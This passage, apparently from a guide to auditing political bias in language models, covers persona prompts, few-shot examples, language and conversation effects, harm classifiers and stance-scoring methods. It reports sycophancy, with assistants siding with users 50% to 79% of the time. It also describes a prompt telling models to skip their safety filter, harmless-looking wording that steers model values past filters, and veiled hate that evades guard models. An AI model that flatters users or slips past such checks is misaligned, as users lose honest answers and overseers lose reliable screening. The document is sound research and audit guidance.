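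This formula measures distance but not direction, and its result depends on where a model starts. The most extreme economic-right persona moved the models 52.0 points on average, compared with 37.8 for the most extreme economic-left one. But the models ended up closer to the left-wing target than to the right-wing one, since most had started on the left. The larger displacement therefore does not mean that they followed right-wing instructions more readily.

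The choice of persona explained about 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% in society scores, while the choice of model explained less than 3% of either. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the persona shares are high partly because they chose personas that span the political range. In a hypothetical example, two models have baseline scores of 40 and 60. If the personas shift each score up or down by 5 points, the difference between the models explains 80% of the variance. If the personas shift each score by 40 points instead, they explain 94%, even though the baselines haven't changed.

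The same reasoning explains a seemingly opposite result. Sakhawat and colleagues (2026), whose study Bućan and colleagues discuss, kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire across 26 models. The choice of model explained more than 90% of the variance. Rewording a questionnaire usually changes answers less than telling a model to answer as a revolutionary, so differences between models made up a larger share of the variance. The low share explained by the choice of model in the persona study is still informative, because it would have been higher if some models had refused to adopt the personas.

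Bućan and colleagues also ran a control that other auditors could copy. They wrote a persona with no ideological content, the "Reflective Inquirer", about as long as the most extreme political personas. It moved DeepSeek-Chat v3.1 by 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 for the four extreme personas. This rules out length as the main cause of the larger shifts, at least for the one model they tested. Auditors can also use the 3.9 points as an estimate of how far a long prompt without politics moves a model.

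An auditor should measure the effect of a supposedly neutral persona before relying on it. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven open-weight models 200,000 descriptions of people's roles, backgrounds and interests. Even without political labels, the answers covered 14% to 35% of the Political Compass for the smallest models and up to 49% for the largest.

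Explicit right-authoritarian labels moved every model in the expected direction, but explicit left-libertarian labels moved three of the four smallest models the wrong way on the economic axis. An auditor who wants to use a persona to produce a known shift should therefore check that the model follows it.

### Example answers

A prompt can also suggest a political position by including a few sample questions and answers. *Political Plasticity* (Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues, 2026) compared such examples with instructions in the system prompt. It measured how much a model's answers to 200 yes-or-no questions about economic and personal freedom differed between a left-wing and a right-wing version of the same prompt.

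The simplest system prompts were one-line instructions such as "Answer based on a left ideology", or the same line with "right". More detailed ones added positions on nine topics, including vaccine mandates and gun control. Neither type had much effect on most models, although GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and the small Gemma 2 model shifted clearly. The researchers then removed the political instructions and put four questions on those topics, with left-wing or right-wing answers, in the user prompt. This produced substantial shifts, mainly on economic freedom, and the shifts grew as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

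The comparison moved the political material from the system prompt to the user prompt and also changed it from a description to worked answers. To separate the effects of these two changes, an auditor would have to test each type of material in each prompt.

The weak effect of system prompts also seems to conflict with the persona study by Bućan and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that most of the models in these early experiments were small and old, while the persona study used large commercial models and longer, more emphatic personas. Bianchi and colleagues themselves found that newer models adapted more reliably.

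They then reversed the test questions, so that "yes" meant less freedom instead of more. A model that had taken on a political position should have reversed its answers too. Instead, most models shifted in the unexpected direction, and by more than before. Only the Gemma and GPT-5 models still followed the expected pattern.

Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the other models had seen similar questionnaires in training. A simpler possibility is that one set of examples made "yes" more likely whatever the question, although the researchers had mixed yes and no answers in the examples to prevent this. In either case, half the questions in an audit should be phrased so that "yes" supports the opposite side. In Bianchi and colleagues' final experiment, which mixed both kinds of question, the GPT-5 models still shifted in all six languages tested, but Llama 3.3 70B hardly shifted in English.

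### Retrieved documents and other languages

Many AI systems search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering. These documents are meant to change answers by supplying facts. For example, a report that rents rose by a third last year gives a model a reason to put more weight on tenants' security. A document can also change an answer by supplying a way of arranging political ideas. To isolate this second effect, an auditor could write two documents with the same facts, one presenting rent control as a matter of individual security and the other as protection for established residents. A third document of the same length on an unrelated subject would show the effect of adding any document at all.

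The effect of language is harder to isolate because translation also changes the questions. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the Political Compass test to five models in English, Spanish and French. GPT-3.5's economic score rose from -5.7 in English to -0.9 in French, while Qwen-2.5's scores stayed nearly the same. Switching from English to another language reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models, depending on the language and the axis, though some of those pairs had been almost tied.

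The researchers then replaced the official Spanish and French questionnaires with independent machine translations. Of 13 shifts that hadn't depended on a handful of questions, 12 kept their direction and remained robust, which is good evidence that the official translations didn't cause them. But when the researchers used paraphrased questionnaires in all three languages, GPT-3.5's 2.1-point economic shift between English and Spanish disappeared. A different questionnaire also produced a different pattern of shifts.

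Other researchers have found almost no effect of language. Weeber and colleagues (2026), as described by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, tested 239 statements from voting advice websites in five Western European languages and found few significant differences. Auditors should test in Spanish if they want to know what Spanish-speaking users receive, but to measure the effect of a prompt, they should compare answers with and without it in the same language.

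### Long conversations

Most of these experiments looked at single answers, but users often talk to a model for many turns. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) separates conversations in which another party tries to change the model's position from tasks in which the model only reads or does research. Either can cause a shift, so an auditor should treat them as two conditions.

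The effect of an opening prompt can also fade. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) told models in the first turn how strongly to express a value, such as benevolence, and then asked 100 questions without repeating the instruction. The answers gradually drifted back toward neutral. An audit that used only first answers would overstate how long such an instruction lasts.

*Model vs. User* (2026) reports that models expressed values strongly at the start of a conversation and more mildly later, even when nobody had steered them toward particular values. If an auditor compares the tenth answer of a steered conversation with the first answer of an unsteered one, the result will mix the effect of the prompt with the effect of conversation length. To avoid this, the auditor needs to compare the tenth answers of both conversations.

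An assistant's answers can also change when the user argues for a view. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a language model play the user in five-turn conversations with 13 assistants on 38 topics. The assistants sided with whatever view the simulated user held at a median rate of 50% when the user asked for their opinion, and 79% when the user argued for the view without asking for an opinion.

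The simulated user adapted to each reply, so no two conversations were the same. This is realistic, but it complicates an audit of a prompt, because a prompt that changes the assistant's first reply also changes what the user says next. A fixed script for the user avoids this, though some lines may then fit the conversation badly.

A user's politics may affect a model's response separately from the position the user defends. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports that models were more receptive to left-leaning than to right-leaning users, and that political orientation still affected receptiveness when the researchers varied it independently of stance. An auditor who always pairs conservative users with conservative arguments can't tell the two effects apart.

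Some studies find little drift. *PoliticsBench* (2026) took eight models through four-stage role-playing scenarios and scored them on a scale from -100 to 100. Their scores changed by 0.6 points on average between the first and last stages, and no model moved by more than 8.5. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) also reports low rates of drift in conversations between simulated personas. With GPT-4o, at most 1.9% of personas changed their position on a value.

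In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), researchers had models debate each other and measured their stance after every turn. Several models moved toward neutral whichever side they were told to take, while Grok stayed strongly supportive when assigned the supporting side. These results suggest that the number of turns matters less than what happens in them. A user who keeps pressing one side is a stronger test than a long role-play.

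### What these experiments leave unknown about configuration

All these studies measure stance or the expression of particular values, not how an answer connects its political concepts. In POLI-SHIFT, for example, open-weight models' answers stayed on the same side in more than 80% of the wording pairs, but the reasons in those answers may still have changed. Where the side did reverse, the scores don't show whether the model gave different reasons or reached a different conclusion from the same reasons.

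One result from Bućan and colleagues comes closer to a change in configuration. In a follow-up experiment, they wrote personas with positions on economics and government authority but not on social tradition. The models' scores on tradition and progress still moved, and the authoritarian, right-wing persona pushed all seven models to the traditional side. This fits the idea that the models connect these positions, but the researchers note that overlap among the questionnaire's items could also explain it. The models only chose from a list of responses, so they gave no reasons to examine.

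Conditions that work for measuring stance can also mislead a coder who is looking for concepts. If a question mentions "the Kiev regime", an answer may repeat the phrase without giving it any role in the argument. A persona that praises order will probably produce answers that mention order. Better evidence of a configuration shift comes from questions on subjects that the prompt doesn't mention, worded identically in every condition.

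Nogueira and colleagues have released their models' full outputs, so coders could check them for changes in reasoning without a new experiment. The conversations are in Brazilian Portuguese, and many of the topics are specific to Brazil.

### A minimal design

This proposed design draws on the controls above. It tests one prompt on one model with 40 questions, five on each of eight topics. At least four of the topics should be absent from the prompt. Each question has two wordings that a person has checked for equivalent meaning, and the political side that a "yes" supports should vary across the set. The questions should ask for a recommendation with reasons in about 150 to 200 words, because the 50 words allowed in POLI-SHIFT leave little room for connections between concepts.

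| Condition | What the auditor adds | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | The point of comparison |
| Second baseline | Nothing | The difference that arises by chance |
| Neutral prompt | A nonpolitical prompt of the same length and layout | The effect of adding any prompt |
| Tested prompt | The prompt under audit | The effect in question |
| Known shift | An instruction to reason from a named ideology | Whether the method can detect a large change |

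With five answers to each wording in each condition, the audit produces 40 × 2 × 5 × 5 = 2,000 answers. The two wordings serve as the paraphrase control. The auditor can compare the answers to each wording within the baseline and check that the tested prompt affects both similarly. To test the effect of example answers, documents or a long conversation, the auditor would replace the neutral prompt with nonpolitical material of the same kind.

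More questions are usually worth more than more repeats. If an auditor scores some feature of each answer and calculates the average shift between two conditions, the variance of that average is roughly

> (v_q + 2v_r / R) / Q

where Q is the number of questions, R is the number of answers per question in each condition, v_q is how much the true shift varies from question to question, and v_r is how much answers to the same question vary. With v_q and v_r both set to 1 for illustration, 40 questions and ten answers give a standard error of 0.17. Twenty answers per question barely change it, while 80 questions with ten answers each reduce it to 0.12 for the same cost. The formula treats questions as independent, which is optimistic when five of them concern the same topic. A small pilot would show how much the answers really vary and whether 40 questions are enough.

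The auditor should ask each question in a new conversation, at the temperature setting the product normally uses. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is. At zero, repeated answers are nearly identical, so the auditor can learn little from them about ordinary variation. Mixing the conditions in random order over the same days also helps, because an unannounced update to the model will then affect all of them. So does recording the exact model version with every answer.

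Refusals need their own category. Bućan and colleagues found that their software recorded unreadable answers as neutral. Correcting this hardly changed their results, but the same error could matter a great deal for a model that refuses a quarter of the questions in one condition and a tenth in another.

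## Screening answers with keyword filters and harm classifiers

An auditor can check 2,000 answers for abusive or dangerous content in a few minutes, for well under a dollar. The check may use a word list, a classifier that scores toxicity, or a guard model, which is a language model trained to sort texts into categories of harm. All three are designed to detect kinds of content chosen in advance, but they differ widely in how well they detect them.

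### From a text to a flag

A keyword filter compares a text with a list of words or phrases. It usually converts the text to lowercase, splits it into words and looks each one up. If it finds a match, it flags the text and reports the matching word, so anyone can see why the text was flagged. A filter with "vermin" on its list flags "These people are vermin", but it also flags "Nobody should call these people vermin" and passes "Decent streets have no room for these people". Operators can combine such lists with trained classifiers. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes a service that lets customers manage their own blocklists and adjust the sensitivity of its content filters.

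A toxicity classifier instead gives each text one or more scores between 0 and 1. Its developers train it to reproduce the labels on thousands of texts marked safe or unsafe. The service described in OpenAI's *Moderation* returns 13 scores, for categories such as hate, harassment and violence. Each score is the model's confidence that the text belongs in the category, so a text that scores 0.9 for hate isn't necessarily more hateful than one that scores 0.6. The operator chooses a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful texts but also flags more harmless ones.

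A guard model can take more context into account because its input is often a whole exchange, including the user's question and the answer being screened. It can then treat the answer "Twenty should be enough" differently when the question was about explosives than when it was about party balloons. Like any language model, it calculates the probability of the next word, here a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". Many guard models then name the category of harm.

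Most guard models come with a fixed set of categories. *TRACE* (2026), which compares downloadable guard models, lists Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard among those that don't accept custom categories. An exception is gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a written policy along with the text and returns a verdict with its reasoning. OpenAI acknowledges in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) that the model can be slow, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

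Perspective API, a toxicity classifier widely used by academics, will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Microsoft will retire Azure Content Moderator on March 15, 2027, and has replaced it with Azure AI Content Safety. OpenAI still offers its moderation service for free, but it plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that policies based on the scores may need recalibrating. An auditor should therefore score all conditions with the same version of a classifier, which is easiest with a downloaded guard model.

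### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the tool flags. In an invented example, a tool screens 1,000 answers, 50 of which are harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 40 | 10 |
| Harmless answers | 20 | 930 |

Precision is 40 / 60, or 67%, and recall is 40 / 50, or 80%. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 73%. The false-alarm rate, the share of harmless answers that the tool flags, is 20 / 950, or 2.1%.

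Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are. If only five of the 1,000 answers were harmful, the same tool would catch four of them and raise about 21 false alarms, so precision would fall to 16%. Ordinary questions about rent or schools should produce few harmful answers, so an auditor should expect many flags to be false alarms.

### Clear cases

Guard models do very well on texts that are plainly harmful or plainly harmless. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested content moderation on such texts and excluded borderline ones. In that test, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B detected 95.8% of harmful model responses with a false-alarm rate of 0.0%. It took 0.13 seconds per text and cost about nine cents per thousand texts. At those rates, screening 2,000 answers would take less than five minutes and cost about 17 cents.

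That test of responses left out hate speech, the category closest to most political answers. In the test of user messages, which did include hate speech, the same model detected 94.9% of harmful texts, again with no false alarms.

Results are worse on less clear-cut material. *RealGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores of 71% to 92% for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B across five collections of model responses. Meta's Llama Guard 4 found only 53% of the harmful responses overall.

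Low recall can also mean that a guard model's categories don't cover the harms in the test. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guard models and six general-purpose language models on the same texts. All four guard models had lower false-alarm rates than the general-purpose models' average of 33%, but Llama Guard 3 missed 35% of harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it was bound to miss some of the others.

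### Harmless texts that get flagged

Researchers use functional test suites to find out which kinds of text cause errors. A suite contains many short texts, each written to test one ability, such as recognizing that a speaker is quoting an insult to reject it. HateCheck introduced this approach to English hate speech detection in 2021. Its successors include a version in ten languages and *SEAHateCheck* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian languages.

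Quotation remains difficult even for language models. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) used HateCheck to test how well three models identify hate speech. The models misjudged 77% to 94% of counter-speech that quotes hate. Llama 3 also misjudged 71% of texts in which speakers reclaim a slur, but only 8% of neutral statements that mention a group. None of the three was a guard model, and all are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current tools.

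Commercial services have made similar mistakes. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five of them between March and August 2024, then coded 928 false alarms by cause. Depending on the service, counter-speech accounted for 6% to 9% of the codes, dialect for 1% to 7%, and neutral statements that mention a group for 6% to 27%. These percentages describe the makeup of the errors, not how often a service flags a text in dialect.

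Hartmann and colleagues also swapped the names of groups in otherwise identical sentences. Most of the marginalized groups received higher hate scores than the dominant groups they replaced, and the difference was largest and most consistent for LGBTQIA+ terms. In Hu's example of the resulting errors, two general-purpose models flagged a sentence about how freeing it was to come out to one's parents.

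Political answers often mention groups and quote slogans, so a model that explains why a slogan is bigoted may get more flags than one that avoids the subject.

### Hostile texts that get through

Classifiers also often miss hostile texts that contain no abusive words. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective API missed 21% of hateful texts in a collection of mostly explicit comments, but 75% in a partly machine-generated collection of mostly implicit ones. Amazon's service missed 8% and 52%, respectively. Google's missed only 2% of the hateful texts in the first collection, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless ones.

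*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the streaming platform Twitch's moderation tool, AutoMod, investigated the cause of such misses. The audit replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 offensive texts that had contained no slurs and that AutoMod had passed. It concluded that AutoMod treats slurs as a sign of hate and handles context poorly.

Modern guard models don't depend on a word list, but they have trouble detecting hostility framed as an argument. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) tested 12 models on hateful social media posts and on rewrites that argue for the same hostile conclusion in reasonable-sounding language. One set of rewrites names the target group, another refers to it in coded terms, and a third also hides the hostility behind disclaimers and hints. The table shows the average percentage of texts that each type of model detected.

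| | Original posts | Group named | Group coded | Hostility veiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older hate speech classifiers | 57.3 | 16.8 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| Proprietary language models | 87.3 | 53.1 | 33.9 | 37.2 |
| Open-weight language models | 91.1 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 26.5 |
| Guard models | 70.4 | 35.1 | 37.7 | 17.8 |
| All 12 models | 76.8 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 21.2 |

Politics and ideology was among the hardest subjects. Su and colleagues say this is because hostility on this subject is often phrased as a policy proposal or an appeal to values, which makes it resemble legitimate debate.

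The steepest drops probably overstate the problem. When three annotators checked a sample, most of them inferred a hostile position in 85% of the texts that name the group, but in only 64% of the veiled ones. Some of the models' apparent misses may therefore be texts that many readers wouldn't flag either. The guard models were small versions, and the test measured only misses, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Still, the guard models detected just 35% of the texts that name the group, far below the 85% in which most annotators inferred hostility.

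In a further experiment, Su and colleagues added the unstated claim about the group that links each text to its conclusion. This raised detection of the veiled texts by Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, from 23% to 92%. The researchers conclude that models mostly fail because they don't reconstruct the missing steps of the argument. The result fits that explanation, but the added claim is often itself hostile, which would also make the text easier to flag.

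### Changes that involve no harmful text

Better detection of hidden hostility would not by itself reveal a configuration shift. A prompt could make answers about welfare, policing and schools all appeal to national belonging where they used to appeal to individual need. If every answer is acceptable, even a guard model with perfect precision and recall should pass them all. It should also pass both answers in the rent-cap pair.

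The tool judges each text alone, so it has no record of what the model used to say about welfare or what it now says about schools. It also checks only for listed harms, and putting belonging ahead of need isn't one of them. A company that wants to block harmful content would have little reason to add it, since many voters think this way.

Someone trying to change a model's values could exploit this gap. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) draw on Freeden's theory in *When Harmless Words Harm* and report that harmless-looking wording can steer models' answers toward a particular value stance without triggering conventional safety filters.

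### Counting flags across conditions

An auditor can get around the limits of judging texts one at a time by counting the flags in each condition and comparing the totals. This works when a prompt makes harmful answers more common, as the reactivated instructions did with Grok in July 2025. In the minimal design proposed earlier, with 400 answers per condition, four flags in the baseline and 40 under the tested prompt would be strong evidence of a change. A difference between four and 12 could still be chance, especially because answers to the same question tend to be similar.

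If neither condition produces any flags, flagged answers are probably rare. By a common rule of thumb, the upper limit on their rate is 3 / n with 95% confidence, where n is the number of independent answers, so the limit for 400 answers is 0.75%. This is useful for safety, but it doesn't show whether the answers have changed in other ways.

Average scores keep information that the threshold discards. The average harassment score could rise from 0.001 to 0.02 without a single flag, and the auditor could test whether that rise exceeds the noise floor, the difference between two baseline runs. The cause would still be uncertain, because the names of some groups raise scores. A prompt that leads a model to discuss discrimination more often could therefore have the same effect as one that makes it more hostile. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content,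 so a condition with more refusals may produce more flags. The auditor needs to read a sample of high-scoring answers from each condition to tell these explanations apart.

Counting flags doesn't help if the change involves nothing on the list of harms. Some guard models accept a written policy, which lets the auditor choose what to flag. The auditor could tell gpt-oss-safeguard to flag any answer that gives established residents a stronger claim than newcomers, and then compare the number of flags in each condition. This could detect a shift toward that idea, but only if the auditor suspected it in advance. The guard model would then be acting as a coder in a content analysis, so the auditor would have to check its decisions against those of human readers.

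## Scoring answers for political stance

A stance score records which side of an issue an answer supports, not how positive or negative its language is. For example, "I am furious that the council still won't cap rents" has negative sentiment but supports a rent cap.

Auditors can measure a model's political stance by giving it a questionnaire with fixed options and converting its choices into numbers, or by letting it answer freely and using a classifier or another language model to score the text.

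### From fixed answers to a position on a scale

Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025), in *Think Again!*, use a simple version of the questionnaire method. They ask ten models 12 to 38 questions on each of 20 topics. On whether the government should regulate AI development more, "strongly agree" scores -1, "agree" -0.5, "neutral" 0, "disagree" 0.5 and "strongly disagree" 1. Each question about AI has its own scoring, so a negative score always means caution about AI and a positive score means optimism.

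To place a model on an axis, the auditor takes a weighted average:

> score = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here aᵢ is the value of the answer to question i, and wᵢ is the weight of that question. A left-right score applies this formula once, with every answer coded so that positive values are right-leaning. A two-axis score applies it once per axis, using different questions for each. Kour and colleagues assigned eight topics, such as abortion and immigration, to an axis from progressive to conservative, and four, such as free speech and socialism, to an axis from individualist to collectivist. Most of the models scored as progressive and collectivist. Whoever designs the test decides which questions belong on an axis, how much weight each question gets, and which answers count as left.

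The Political Compass does not publish the weights of its 62 statements. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked them out by submitting 372 randomly completed questionnaires to the test's website and recording the coordinates it returned. They fitted a scoring formula to 322 of these questionnaires, and it predicted the coordinates of the other 50 with a typical error of about 0.003 points on axes that run from -10 to 10.

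| | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that count | 18 | 43 |
| Average effect of going from one extreme answer to the other | 1.11 points | 0.47 points |
| Standard deviation under random answering | 1.98 points | 1.24 points |

The remaining statement, about stopping multinationals from creating monopolies, doesn't affect either coordinate. Both axes are about 20 points wide, so each of the 18 economic statements must count more than twice as much as a social one. A prompt that reverses a single economic answer can therefore move a model by more than a point. An auditor who finds a one-point shift should check how many answers produced it.

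The center of the compass doesn't represent average opinion in any country. The test has been online since 2001, and Debevc and colleagues know of no substantial revision to its statements or weights. They recommend reading the coordinates as relative positions within a fixed, dated framework.

### Why random answers look moderate

Each scored statement has two answers that move the respondent one way along its axis and two that move them the other way. If a model chooses at random, these movements cancel out on average. One random questionnaire may score a point or two from the center, but the average of several hundred will be very close to it.

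A model that always chooses the same answer gets an economic score of zero, because agreeing moves the respondent right on nine economic statements and left on the other nine. The social statements split 31 to 12, so a model that always picked "strongly disagree" because it came first would land 4.36 points from the center on the social axis, regardless of what the statements said.

To remove this error, Debevc and colleagues presented the options in four arrangements: the original and three that reversed the order of the answers, their letter or number labels, or both. Averaging over the arrangements moves the score of a model that always chooses the first option, or always chooses "A", back to the center. However, this also makes a model that ignores the questions look like a centrist.

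The researchers therefore also counted how many of a model's individual answers pointed toward the libertarian left, where earlier studies had placed most models. For Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model they tested, the share was 50% on both axes, as expected by chance. It scored near the center because it wasn't responding consistently to the statements. For Gemma 3 27B, the shares were 71% on economic statements and 70% on social ones.

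A model can also move toward the center without changing sides, by expressing its positions more mildly. When told to answer as a centrist, Gemma 3 27B chose a "strongly" option on 21% of economic statements, down from 61%. But 64% of its economic answers were still on the left, and 71% of its social answers were still on the libertarian side. A coordinate combines direction and strength, so an auditor should report the two separately.

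### Random answers and sensitivity to the prompt

In 2024, Röttger and colleagues questioned whether the political scores researchers were publishing for language models were robust. Debevc and colleagues cited that warning and responded by measuring how much a score depends on how a researcher runs the test.

The researchers tested eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. They ran each model with five personas and a baseline, at its usual numerical precision and in two compressed versions. Each combination of model, persona and precision was tested in 300 set-ups, so each model went through 5,400 set-ups of 62 statements. The set-ups varied eight features of the test, including the language (14 in all), the wording of the instructions and the order of the options. These features allow 134,400 combinations, so the researchers chose a sample in which each value of a feature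 appeared about equally often.

Instead of asking for one answer, they read off the probability the model gave to each of the four options. This let them calculate both the average score and its spread for every set-up, and then divide the total variance into two parts:

> Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

C is a coordinate and s is a set-up. The first term is answer randomness, or how much the score varies when the prompt stays the same. The second is prompt sensitivity, or how much the average score varies between prompts.

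In an invented example, one model scores -4 or 0 with equal probability whatever the prompt, so its variance of 4 comes entirely from randomness in its answers. Another model always scores -4 with half of the prompts and 0 with the other half, so its variance is also 4 but comes entirely from sensitivity to the prompt. An auditor who repeated a single prompt 100 times would see only the first model's variation.

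Setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve this problem. When Debevc and colleagues lowered the temperature for the four largest models, answers became less random but more sensitive to the prompt, and total variability stayed roughly the same. A model that is slightly more likely to answer "agree" than "disagree" will answer "agree" every time at temperature zero, but a small change of wording can switch its answer to "disagree".

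Changing the language often moved coordinates by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, which is small compared with the effect of a strong persona. Gemma 3 12B's economic score moved from -2.73 to 6.94 when it was given the persona of a laissez-faire supporter, and to -7.42 when it was given that of a Marxist. But an operator's prompt that only hints at a political outlook might move a model no further than a change of language does.

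A prompt can also change a score by making a model more agreeable. One of the introductory texts instructed models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". In a version of the test where the models wrote out their answers first, this moved all 12 model variants toward the authoritarian end, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. Agreement with a statement about racial superiority rose sharply, but agreement with one about astrology rose almost as much. The models seem to have become more likely to agree with statements in general rather than adopting an authoritarian outlook.

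### Reading a stance from free text

Before scoring free text, the auditor has to define the target, such as "a cap on rent increases", and decide how to treat answers that take no side. A classifier trained for natural language inference can compare the answer with a statement such as "The author supports capping rents." It estimates the probability that the answer implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither. If an answer has a 0.90 probability of implying support and a 0.03 probability of implying opposition, the auditor can subtract the second from the first and record a stance of 0.87. Averaging such scores over many policies, with right-wing positions coded as positive, gives a left-right score.

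A judging model, like those that scored the free-text answers in POLI-SHIFT, instead takes the question, the answer and written instructions, and returns a label or a number. It needs the same safeguards, which are hiding the condition from it and having people score a sample of the answers.

Free text and fixed options can give different results, as they did in POLI-SHIFT. Debevc and colleagues had models write an answer in English and then choose the option that best matched it. The choice agreed with the stance stated in the text 95% of the time, but only 75% of the time for the smallest model. Letting the Qwen models reason before answering moved them 0.33 points to the left on the economic axis, though other recommended settings changed at the same time. An auditor should use the same format in every condition.

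Other researchers have replaced the questions. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) uses thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. It includes every motion from a given period, which leaves the researchers less room to favor certain issues. *PoliticsBench* uses role-play scenarios that put growing pressure on models to take a side, and judging models also score how firmly the tested models commit. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) collects one-sentence answers in several languages and reports a confidence interval around each average stance. These tests address much of the criticism of the Political Compass, though they still measure only positions and values.

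### The tests published by OpenAI and Anthropic

In late 2025, two developers published tests that look for signs that a model treats political views unequally. The tests do not place the model on a left-right scale.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics. The questions on each topic come in five versions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. For example, a neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while a charged one begins with the statement that the country "is being invaded". Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides on 150 topics. One request in a pair might be to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other to argue for the Republicans'.

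| Developer | Measure | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Personal political expression | Opinions the model presents as its own |
| OpenAI | Asymmetric coverage | Emphasis on one legitimate view, or omission of others |
| OpenAI | User escalation | Language that amplifies the user's political slant |
| OpenAI | User invalidation | Language that dismisses the user's viewpoint |
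| OpenAI | Political refusals | Declining to answer without a valid reason |
| Anthropic | Even-handedness | Similar depth, engagement and evidence for both sides |
| Anthropic | Opposing perspectives | Caveats and counterarguments |
| Anthropic | Refusals | Declining to help with either request |

Only the first measure comes close to measuring stance. A model could escalate a user's anger without stating a position, or it could take no side but write three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other.

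OpenAI used its own GPT-5 thinking model to grade answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 (strong bias). GPT-4o scored 0.107 and o3 scored 0.138, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Even the reference answers that the company wrote as models of objectivity did not score zero. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. OpenAI estimated from a sample of real traffic that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's conversations have nothing to do with politics, so an auditor can't use that figure to judge how often political answers are biased.

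Anthropic's even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. Anthropic ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt and the others with one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers and was also one of the models tested. GPT-5's even-handedness ratings matched Sonnet 4.5's 92% of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time.

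Graders can agree on most ratings and still differ in what they count as even-handed. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5, one of the graders, sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

Both companies have since replaced the models in these comparisons. Anthropic still included political even-handedness in its 2026 evaluation of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Another approach is to ask the public. Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

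OpenAI's measure of asymmetric coverage comes closest to detecting a configuration shift, because it concerns what an answer emphasizes or leaves out. But the grader checks for missing political perspectives. If a prompt made a model defend both parties' housing policies as ways of protecting established residents, the two answers could be equally thorough and respectful, and neither company's test measures the idea the answers share.

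### Averages that hide opposite positions

A model can also get a moderate score by combining strong left-wing positions with strong right-wing ones. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 43 models for this pattern, using bills from Congress, Supreme Court cases and 46 questions from a survey of American voters.

They also took users' questions from real political conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and sent them to five newer models. Three judging models classified each answer as liberal, neutral or conservative, and the majority label was used. The table gives results for 883 conversations.

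| | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Liberal minus conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT answers | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | 6.3 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 7.1 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | 23.5 points |

Grok and the original GPT models have almost the same net score, but Grok took a side far more often, leaning conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice and economic systems. The exact percentages are uncertain because all three judges agreed on the label for only 52% to 64% of the answers, depending on the model.

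The survey questions produced a similar result for Mistral Large, which gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. This mix was unusual, since across all models and issues only about 3% of positions were more conservative than the average strong Republican's, while about half were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's. For most models, averaging across issues loses information about how far left they are on each issue more than it cancels out opposite extremes.

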